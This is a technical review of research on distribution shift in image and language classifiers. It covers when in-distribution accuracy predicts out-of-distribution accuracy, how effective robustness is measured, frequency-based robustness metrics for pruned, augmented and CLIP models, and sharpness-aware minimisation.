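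OOD accuracy could fall as accuracy on the original test set rises. If cows mostly stand on grass in the training photographs and mostly on sand in the OOD ones, relying on the background makes a network more accurate on the training photographs and less accurate on the OOD ones. Features that are predictive in the training data but not elsewhere are called spurious.

Teney and colleagues started with ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers with ten passes, this downward trend was no longer visible, and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel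 and colleagues had reported.

These classifiers covered only a narrow range of ID accuracies, so Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. The falling trend then became obvious, alongside a rising one for weaker models. Few people would train classifiers this way for practical use, so the number of these classifiers is little evidence of how common the trade-off is. But the researchers also found falling trends without the penalty on four of five other datasets, to different extents. On two of these, stopping training at the highest ID accuracy clearly sacrificed OOD accuracy.

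Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, so the spurious correlation alone did not reverse the trend. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5, the trend reversed among networks that had memorised every training label. It remained positive but was weaker among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

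Their explanation involves nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. To memorise a wrongly labelled image, a network has to use something that distinguishes it from correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features for this. Each feature has little influence, but a shift can change many of them at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives each nuisance feature it uses a weight of 0.1 and never scores a correctly classified positive example above 1. A shift moves each of these features by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with independent Gaussian variation of standard deviation 1. The theorem guarantees that the classifier will then misclassify at least 34% of these examples if it uses 30 nuisance features, and more than 99.9% if it uses 100.

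More data may make this worse, because at the same noise rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. However, a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme for a real dataset, and in another of their experiments, on coloured digits, the trend stayed positive when there was little label noise.

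### Whether benchmarks with a line test robustness

Many benchmarks show a rising line even though spurious features can reverse the trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these benchmarks contain no shift that makes spurious features harmful. It derives conditions under which a shift does reveal a model's reliance on such features, and shows that the line disappears when they hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data or become much less informative.

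Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will do well on more X-rays of the same kind, and also at a second hospital where treated patients are just as common. Across networks, accuracy at the second hospital can therefore rise with accuracy on the original test set. But a network that relies on the tube fails on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, who are the ones who need it.

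This limits what a line can show about spurious features, but the line is still useful for prediction. Someone who expects a shift like the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can use ID accuracy to choose a model.

A positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on a whole test set can also hide a negative one on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of OOD images on which the correlation is negative. For 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 (77%), it was −0.60. Accuracy on the full set averages over all the images, so the models with higher ID accuracy must have gained enough on the remaining 23% to outweigh their losses on the selected images.

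The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, because one can find almost any pattern by choosing images after seeing the results. On the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though weaker, even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones. The result varies greatly by dataset. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the OOD images. The researchers wrote in the preprint that the rising line is "often" an artefact of pooling different images, but in the published abstract only that it "can be".

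### Pretraining data and effective robustness

Models rise above the line mainly because they were trained on broader data, but broader data don't always have that effect. On CIFAR-10 and on satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised both accuracies but left models on the line. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. This may be because ImageNet shows objects from many angles. That would help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

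Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied datasets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another trained on the same images did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Training on fewer ImageNet images or classes lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

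CLIP models appeared much more robust for their ImageNet accuracy, but they don't train on ImageNet, so that isn't really their ID accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The CLIP models mostly did better on ImageNetV2 relative to their ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better relative to their accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. In each case, the models that seemed more robust hadn't trained on the distribution used as the baseline.

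Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both test sets at once, fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit(OOD accuracy) = a·logit(accuracy on first ID set) + b·logit(accuracy on second ID set) + c

Effective robustness is then the actual OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the plane predicts. The table gives averages over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a set of sketches and a set of artworks and other renditions:

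| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet accuracy only (points) | Effective robustness, both ID accuracies (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet models, in the LAION comparison | −5.1 | 0.0 |

On the sketches, R-squared for the LAION comparison rose from 0.28 with one ID test set to 0.94 with two. Adding a second predictor cannot worsen the fit to the models used for fitting, so checking it on other models is more important. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Some gains remained, including 7.5 points for these models on artworks and other renditions. Networks that average the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning kept about 10 points on sketches, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them because their training distribution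 is unclear.

The correction also has a weakness. If LAION contains many sketches, accuracy on a LAION test set partly measures accuracy on sketches, so we should expect it to predict performance on them. Shi and colleagues assume that their ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD sets, but acknowledge that the OOD sets may be less OOD for models trained on such broad data.

Effective robustness therefore isn't a fixed property of a model. The same CLIP models have an effective robustness of 22.6 or 1.3 points depending on the choice of ID test sets, and a different group of baseline models would also change the number. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is the same either way, so someone who needs a classifier for sketches still has good reason to choose it.

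### Language and vision-language models

The results for language are also mixed. Teney and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts are severe. In question answering, where the shifts are milder, the two rose together. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to detect toxic comments. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated on the full OOD set of 52,823 comments, but the researchers could select about half of the comments on which the correlation was negative. These models are small and old, and each was trained on a clearly defined ID dataset, so the result may not carry over to current large language models.

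They also tested vision-language models, which connect images with text, without training them on the tasks. On the images chosen to make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises, the two accuracies had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 for these models. This doesn't show that the models ignore spurious features, because they weren't deliberately trained on either the ID or the OOD images. Both sets may be OOD for them, or both may be ID, since many of these datasets are public and could be in the training data.

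For models trained on web-scale data, the difficulty is therefore finding one test set that is clearly ID and another that is clearly OOD. Like Li and colleagues on ImageNet-C, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training data may already include the test domains. The method of Shi and colleagues requires knowing what every model trained on, which is impossible for outsiders if a company keeps its training data private. A strong correlation between two benchmarks can still help in choosing between such models, but it is weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar data.

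### Prediction without explanation

Even a perfectly linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy wouldn't explain what makes a model robust. In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, both accuracies are high when a classifier's weights point in nearly the same direction as μ. ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy because both depend on that direction. ID accuracy is a result of what the network has learned, so a model's high ID accuracy doesn't explain which features it uses or why they still work after the shift.

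ID accuracy also can't explain effective robustness. The errors from a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the predictor, so among the models used to fit the line, ID accuracy has no linear relation to how far a model lies above or below the line on the fitted scale. If two models have the same ID accuracy but one is more robust, something else must explain the difference, such as the training data or the features the models rely on.

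The difference matters when improving a model, not just when choosing one. Most changes that raise in-distribution accuracy also raise accuracy on ImageNetV2, largely regardless of why they work. But on Camelyon17, choosing the number of training passes by in-distribution accuracy can produce a classifier that is worse at detecting tumours in slides from a new hospital.

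## Pruned, augmented and CLIP models compared through image frequencies

In-distribution (ID) accuracy can't explain why some models lie above the trend line, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested seven other metrics alongside it. Four of the seven measure how a network's predictions change as the frequencies in an image change.

### Frequency, amplitude and phase

Any digital image is a sum of waves, which look like light and dark stripes. A wave's frequency is how many times its stripes repeat across the image. Low frequencies produce gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies produce fine detail, such as fur. A wave's amplitude is how much its light and dark stripes differ in brightness, and its phase is where the stripes are positioned.

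Three rows of four pixels show the difference. Each number is the brightness of a pixel:

- (6, 6, 2, 2) is a wave that repeats once across the row.
- (2, 6, 6, 2) is the same wave moved along by one pixel. It has the same frequency and amplitude but a different phase.
- (6, 2, 6, 2) repeats twice, which is the highest frequency that four pixels can show.

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) calculates the amplitude and phase of each wave that makes up an image, and its inverse turns them back into the image. The phases determine most of what we recognise, because edges appear where waves line up. An image with the phases of a frog photograph and the amplitudes of a truck photograph still looks like a frog, though distorted.

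*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that ImageNet networks reached 50% accuracy using only high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to humans. A network that relies on such detail may do well on ordinary photographs but fail when noise hides that detail.

### Low-, mid- and high-frequency shifts

To classify a corruption by frequency, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues subtract each original CIFAR-10 test image from its corrupted copy. They then compute the power (squared amplitude) of the difference at each frequency and average it over all images.

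| Main frequencies | Shifts from CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| Low | CIFAR-10.1, brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |
| Mid | warping, pixelation, JPEG compression, and motion, zoom, glass and defocus blur |
| High | Gaussian noise, impulse noise, shot noise |

Gaussian noise is high-frequency here only relative to photographs. It is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the noise stands out at high ones.

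Because CIFAR-10.1 consists of new photographs, with no originals to subtract, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compare the average power of the two test sets, class by class. This can miss changes that subtraction would catch. For example, if every image in one set were (6, 6, 2, 2) and every image in the other were (2, 6, 6, 2), the sets would have identical average power, but subtracting the first from the second would give (−4, 0, 4, 0). The low-frequency label is therefore less certain for CIFAR-10.1 than for the corruptions.

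### What the metrics measure

The Jacobian of a network is a table of slopes, each measuring how much one output changes with one pixel. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. A network with a low Jacobian norm should be more robust to small random changes to an image. But slopes only describe tiny changes, and fog or noise can alter an image a lot.

Pixel interpolation covers larger changes. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, gradually fade one image x₀ into another image x₁:

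x_λ = (1 − λ)·x₀ + λ·x₁

They record how smoothly the network's predictions change as λ goes from 0 to 1. Among six networks tested on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had predictions that were smoother between images of the same class and less smooth between images of different classes. This makes sense, since a good classifier should give a steady answer within a class and switch quickly at the boundary. The 2022 study uses both the within-class and between-class versions.

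Its own metrics change only the amplitudes or only the phases. To make an amplitude path, the researchers:

1. pick two test images at random, crop them to a standard size and normalise their pixels;
2. use the DFT to split them into amplitudes a₀ and a₁ and phases p₀ and p₁;
3. mix the amplitudes as (1 − λ)·a₀ + λ·a₁, for 100 evenly spaced values of λ;
4. combine each mixture with the first image's phases, p₀, and invert the DFT, which gives 100 images;
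5. run the network on all 100 and record the probability it gives to each class.

A phase path keeps the amplitudes of the first image and mixes the phases. Amplitude paths usually leave the object recognisable to the end, while phase paths soon make it unrecognisable. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of path change only the lowest 40% of frequencies. On ImageNet, phase paths change the lowest 20% of frequencies and amplitude paths all frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues chose these cut-offs by looking at the resulting images. They average each metric over 5,000 paths for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for ImageNet.

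They summarise the predictions along a path in two ways. The high-frequency fraction treats the 100 probabilities for a class as a signal and takes its DFT:

high-frequency fraction = amplitude above the threshold / total amplitude

after averaging the amplitudes over the classes. "Frequency" here means how quickly the predictions change along the path, not how fine the stripes in an image are. The threshold is 10% of the maximum frequency. With 100 images the maximum is 50 cycles, so anything that repeats more than five times along the path counts as high. The fraction is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

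The consistent distance is the position of the first image that the network labels differently from the original. If it labels the first 61 images a frog and the 62nd a truck, the distance is 62. A robust network should have a low high-frequency fraction and a high consistent distance.

The amplitude and phase metrics use only the network's own predictions, not the correct labels. A network that predicted "frog" for every image would therefore get the best possible scores, so the metrics can only be useful for comparing networks that are already reasonably accurate.

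### Pruned networks

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, compared three types:

- Traditional pruning removes the smallest weights, either once after training or gradually during it.
- Rewinding alternates between training and pruning. After each round it resets the learning rate, and in one version also the remaining weights, to earlier values.
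- Initialisation pruning doesn't train the weights at all. It searches a random network for a subset of weights that already classifies images well.

Earlier studies had found that pruning harms robustness. Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same for traditional pruning, but rewinding moderately improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and initialisation pruning improved it more, even where accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself fell slightly. They also added noise of one frequency at a time to the test images. Removing 80% of one network's weights by initialisation pruning lowered its error by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies.

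Pruned networks are therefore good candidates for models above the trend line. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned three convolutional architectures (Conv8, VGG16 and ResNet18) by 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. For each architecture and type of pruning, they fitted a line between each metric and the accuracy on each shift. The table shows the R-squared for ID accuracy, averaged over the three architectures. A minus sign in brackets means the average slope is negative.

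| Shift | Traditional | Rewinding | Initialisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 (low) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Brightness (low) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Contrast (low) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur (mid) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Pixelation (mid) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.33 (−) |
| Gaussian noise (high) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.47 (−) |
| Impulse noise (high) | 0.00 | 0.50 (−) | 0.39 (−) |

ID accuracy predicts robustness well for these low-frequency shifts but poorly for noise, and the other metrics don't predict it well for noise either. For Gaussian noise, none of the eight metrics has an R-squared above 0.25 with traditional pruning or rewinding. With initialisation pruning, the highest is 0.49, for the phase high-frequency fraction. But its slope is positive, so networks whose predictions were more sensitive to phase tended to do better on noisy images, the opposite of what the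 metric is supposed to show.

The Jacobian norm rarely helps. It works mainly with rewinding on mid-frequency corruptions, where it is the best metric for pixelation (0.75). Within-class pixel interpolation does well on most of the shifts where ID accuracy also does well, so it adds little beyond ID accuracy.

Averaging over three architectures makes some of these numbers hard to interpret. For JPEG compression with initialisation pruning, ID accuracy has an average R-squared of 0.51 but an average slope of only −0.06. One possible reason is that the line rises for one architecture and falls for another, which would cancel the slopes but not the R-squared values. ID accuracy would then be informative within each architecture, but only to someone who knew whether the line rose or fell.

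The fits may also use few points. Rewinding has two methods and five sparsity levels, which makes ten combinations per architecture. With ten points, a metric unrelated to accuracy still gets an R-squared of about 0.11 on average, so values of 0.1 or 0.2 in these results are close to what chance would produce.

### Augmented networks and matching spectra

For the second experiment, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained the same kinds of pruned network in three ways: without augmentation, with added Gaussian noise, and with AugMix, which randomly alters each training image and mixes the results with the original. The R-squared for ID accuracy depends heavily on the augmentation:

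| Shift | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 (low) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Brightness (low) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast (low) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur (mid) | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Pixelation (mid) | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise (high) | 0.23 (−) | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Impulse noise (high) | 0.32 (−) | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The amplitude metrics and within-class pixel interpolation predict accuracy better in the same cases. For Gaussian noise, the amplitude high-frequency fraction has an R-squared of 0.25 without augmentation and 0.79 with noise training. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues attribute this to how closely the training images match the shifted images in their spectrum, meaning their power at each frequency. A closer match goes with higher accuracy on the shifted images and makes several metrics better at predicting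 that accuracy.

The most striking result has a simpler explanation. Noisy test images are hardly OOD for a network trained on noisy images, so predicting its accuracy on them from its ID accuracy is much like predicting one ID score from another. Matching spectra usefully describe this case, but we would see the same result if what mattered was having trained on that particular kind of noise.

Other experiments support a broader role for frequency. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, training on Gaussian noise raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under contrast changes. The networks had learned to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which fog and contrast changes affect most. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) reports that networks trained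 with common augmentations remain sensitive to noise whose frequencies differ from those in training.

But training on noise with the same spectrum as a corruption is not enough to make a network robust to it. The 2019 study also trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on real fog fell from 96% to 91% at the lightest level and from 74% to 46% at the heaviest. The researchers suggest that photographs have so much of their content at low frequencies that a network can't easily learn to ignore those frequencies. Another possible reason is that the noise matches fog's amplitudes but not its phases, so it doesn't look like fog.

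The order in which a model sees image frequencies during training may matter too. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a curriculum that starts with low-frequency images and adds high frequencies later. Compared with a baseline, the models were more robust to low-frequency corruptions and more sensitive to high-frequency ones. The researchers attribute this to the high-frequency detail late in training. An average spectrum of the training data wouldn't show that timing.

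The effect of a shift also depends on the task. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that the lightest fog in ImageNet-C cut a ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 70% on tasks that depend on texture, but hardly affected it on CIFAR-10. On the texture tasks, the network had learned to rely on low-frequency cues that fog changes. Removing those frequencies from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. To predict how much harm fog will do, we therefore need to know which frequencies the network uses as well as which ones fog changes.

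### CLIP and other ImageNet models

The third experiment uses 33 CLIP models. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet, by matching them to descriptions of the classes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises its ID accuracy but reduces its effective robustness. Averaging the weights of the two versions can combine the advantages of both:

weights = (1 − α)·(zero-shot weights) + α·(fine-tuned weights)

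Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took 11 such mixtures for each of three CLIP networks and compared them with 28 standard ImageNet models and five that other researchers had trained to resist corruptions, mostly through data augmentation. The table gives R-squared values for three metrics, separately for the CLIP models and the other 33. "Distance" is the consistent distance along amplitude paths, and "phase" is the high-frequency fraction along phase paths.

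| Shift | ID accuracy, CLIP | Distance, CLIP | Phase, CLIP | ID accuracy, others | Distance, others | Phase, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Artworks and other renditions | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
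| Sketches | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.26 |

For CLIP, the amplitude and phase metrics often reach 0.9 or more where ID accuracy does poorly. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP is more robust because it is less sensitive to changes in amplitude and phase.

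The phase metric doesn't support this as a general explanation. Its slope is negative for CLIP on every shift in the table, as the explanation predicts, but positive for all the other models, where less sensitivity to phase goes with lower accuracy. The amplitude high-frequency fraction also explains little outside CLIP. Its R-squared on these shifts is 0.81 to 0.95 for CLIP and 0.00 to 0.14 for the rest.

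The Jacobian norm has an R-squared of up to 0.75 for CLIP, but the relationship seems to run in the wrong direction, with a larger norm going with higher accuracy. The slopes round to zero, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues print them as 0.0 rather than the −0.0 they use for small negative values, which suggests the slopes are positive.

The 33 CLIP models are also much less varied than their number suggests, because they lie on three paths between a zero-shot and a fine-tuned network. Anything that changes steadily along those paths may correlate strongly with accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found another such property, kurtosis, which is high when a few of a network's internal features are far more active than the rest. Kurtosis closely followed effective robustness between zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, although it has no obvious connection with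 image frequencies. High R-squared values on such paths are therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

Crabbé and colleagues used a better control, CLIP models that were trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures and were not robust. These models had no unusually active features, so kurtosis distinguished robust models from non-robust ones. The number of distinct concepts a model represents did not, because it was high in these models too. A similar comparison would show whether low sensitivity to amplitude and phase is specific to robust models or comes with CLIP's training method.

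### A metric that is always first or second

The amplitude consistent distance does much better than the conclusion of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues might suggest. They also fitted lines to all 66 ImageNet models together, on five natural shifts and 15 corruptions, and this metric's R-squared is between 0.74 and 0.96 on all 20. It is the best or joint best of the eight metrics on 16 shifts and second on the other four (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, brightness and JPEG compression).

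The distance predicts performance within the CLIP models and within the others, not just the difference between the two groups. Among the CLIP models, its R-squared is at least 0.75 on every shift. Among the others, it is at least 0.67 on every shift except ImageNet-A, where it is 0.15. The distance also predicts how well the five models trained to resist corruptions do on noisy and pixelated images, about as accurately as it does for the standard models, whereas ID accuracy fails to predict this.

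On ImageNet, no metric is consistently the best, but one is consistently strong when all the models are pooled. The published wording allows for this. The preprint's claim that no metric is even a strong explanation fits CIFAR-10, where every metric fails on some kinds of noise, but it does not fit these ImageNet results. Small differences can also decide which metric is best. On ImageNetV2, the distance beats ID accuracy among CLIP models by 0.95 to 0.94, and a slightly different collection of models could reverse that.

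The distance may fail on CIFAR-10 because the paths there leave the highest frequencies unchanged, and noise disturbs those frequencies most relative to the original image. On ImageNet, amplitude paths change every frequency. Another possible explanation is that the ImageNet models vary more in architecture and training. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but it would be easy to test the first by recomputing the distance on CIFAR-10 with paths that cover all frequencies.

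Even on ImageNet, the distance predicts the order of the models better than it predicts their accuracy. Its slope varies from 0.02 to 0.09 between shifts. Someone facing a new shift could use the distance to choose a model, but would need labelled examples to know how much accuracy the model will lose.

### Tests with other frequency measures

Later work has mostly used different measures. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained only on ImageNet and differ only in training method. This makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, because differences between architectures can't create or hide a correlation.

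They filtered the test images to keep only low or only high frequencies and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its normal accuracy. They also measured whether each network relied more on shape or texture, and which frequencies of noise disturbed it most. None of these properties explained performance on every kind of test.

A preference for low frequencies helped against adversarial attacks but had no meaningful correlation with most other results across all the models. Some ability to use high frequencies was associated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, though the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point. These relationships often differed between networks trained on adversarial images and the other networks.

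This supports the claim that no single property explains OOD robustness, but not the suggestion that one may explain ID generalisation. The properties failed as a general explanation in Gavrikov and Keuper's test, which includes ID accuracy. The clearest pattern they found for shape and texture was on ID data, where networks that relied more on shape were less accurate. They also count ImageNetV2 as ID data, whereas Fridovich-Keil and colleagues count it as a shift. ImageNet accuracy was a better guide than most of these properties. Its average rank correlation with the other benchmarks was 0.79, excluding adversarial attacks and one set of heavily stylised images.

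Two other papers propose new measures. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) measures a network's sensitivity to each frequency directly, by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient, and doesn't need paths between images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) introduces a frequency-based measure of how simple a CLIP model's function is and reports strong links with performance. Neither paper compares its measure with the amplitude distance on the same models, so neither shows that the amplitude distance is obsolete.

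### Why the contrast with flatness is not a fair comparison

The training sweep by Jiang and colleagues, on which the ID half of the claim rests, differs from the study by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Fridovich-Keil and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | small CIFAR-10 networks that differ in seven hyperparameters | pruned CIFAR-10 networks, 33 CLIP models and 33 other ImageNet models |
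| Outcome | generalisation gap on the original test set | accuracy on shifted test sets |
| Flatness | measured in several ways | not measured |
| Main scores | rank correlations | R-squared of a straight line |
| Averaging | over hyperparameters | over three architectures on CIFAR-10, with each shift separate |

The most serious problem is the missing flatness measure, because flatness might succeed on shifts where all eight metrics fail.

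The scores are also hard to compare. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues highlight R-squared values above 0.5. The best flatness measure in the ID sweep had a tau of 0.484. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, their R-squared is

R² = sin²(π·tau/2)

which is about 0.47 for that tau. This is only a rough conversion, because the sweep's data needn't be normal. But it suggests that the success of flatness on ID data would narrowly miss the mark that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use for OOD data. The amplitude distance exceeds that mark on all 20 ImageNet shifts.

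If networks all label their training images perfectly, ranking them by the gap between training and shifted accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by shifted accuracy alone. But heavily pruned networks may not fit their training data perfectly, and a zero-shot CLIP model has no training accuracy on ImageNet.

The range of models also differs. The ID sweep varied depth and width, and a good measure had to rank networks across those changes. On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fit a separate line for each architecture. This makes the task easier because a metric doesn't have to work across architectures, but networks that share an architecture may differ less in accuracy, and a small range tends to lower R-squared.

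*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) comes closer to comparing flatness and frequency directly, because it measures both the curvature of the training loss and the sensitivity to noise at each frequency in the same CIFAR-10 networks, with 90% of their weights removed. Of the pruned networks, the one trained with the paper's new method had the lowest curvature, and it also lost less accuracy on average when noise was added at individual frequencies. But the comparison covers only four pruned networks and one unpruned one, and the training method could have improved flatness and robustness separately.

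RobustNets, the collection of CIFAR-10 networks that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues released with their paper, would allow a larger test. It includes the weights of the pruned and augmented networks, the value of every metric and the code. Anyone could compute adaptive sharpness for these networks and add it to the same regressions as a ninth metric, on both the original test set and the shifted ones. No published study seems to have done this, or to have tried the amplitude and phase metrics on a new collection of models.

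## Experiments that change training to make models flatter or more robust

Adding flatness to those regressions would only show whether it correlates with robustness. To test whether flatness causes good generalisation, researchers change the training to make networks flatter or sharper, then measure whether accuracy changes. These experiments aren't conclusive either, because a change in training usually affects more than one property.

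### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

The best-known training method that seeks flat solutions is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. SAM instead tries to lower the highest loss nearby:

max L_S(w + ε), over all changes ε of length at most ρ

This maximum is higher at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, even if the ordinary loss is zero at both.

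Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it in four steps for each batch of images:

1. Compute the gradient g at w, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to w and take a normal training step using the second gradient.

The two-weight network f(x) = u·v·x, trained with the loss ½(uv − 1)², shows how sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours flatter weights. SAM computes one gradient at the current weights and a second after moving the weights a distance ρ along the first, then updates the original weights using the second. With u = 10, v = 0.11 and ρ = 0.05, the first gradient is (0.011, 1) and the second is about (0.096, 6). For a small step size η, a descent step using the first gradient leaves u² − v² unchanged, but a step using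 the second lowers it by about 0.6η. SAM therefore moves the weights towards balanced values such as (1, 1), which are flatter but compute the same function as any others with uv = 1. If SAM helps a real network, it must do so by changing the function the network computes.

In 2020, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* reported lower ID error for a wide range of networks, and several of the results were records at the time:

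| Network and data | Test error without SAM (%) | Test error with SAM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 passes through the data | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 400 passes | 22.3 | 20.9 |

SAM computes two gradients per step, so the CIFAR comparisons let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes over the training data. In one WideResNet, SAM lowered the largest curvature of the loss from about 24 to 1.

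Two details in the same paper already suggested that the flatness of the full training loss didn't fully explain SAM's results. First, SAM worked better when each small group of examples had its own uphill step, although the theory behind it concerns the whole training set. Second, restoring the terms of the true gradient that step 4 leaves out should bring SAM closer to its stated objective, but it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

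### Equally flat solutions, one good and one bad

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) looked for cases where some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and checked whether SAM fails there. In their task, each example has 30 inputs that are either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the sum of the curvatures.

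If the hidden units have biases (constants added to their inputs), one of the flattest solutions memorises the data. Each example is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a straight cut can separate any corner from all the others. A hidden unit with a bias can therefore respond to a single training example, and a network with one of these units per example fits the training data perfectly. It outputs zero for everything else, so it is right on about 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

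This network is as flat as possible because of how little each example has to involve. For a network that fits its training data exactly, the sum of the curvatures is

(2/n)·Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

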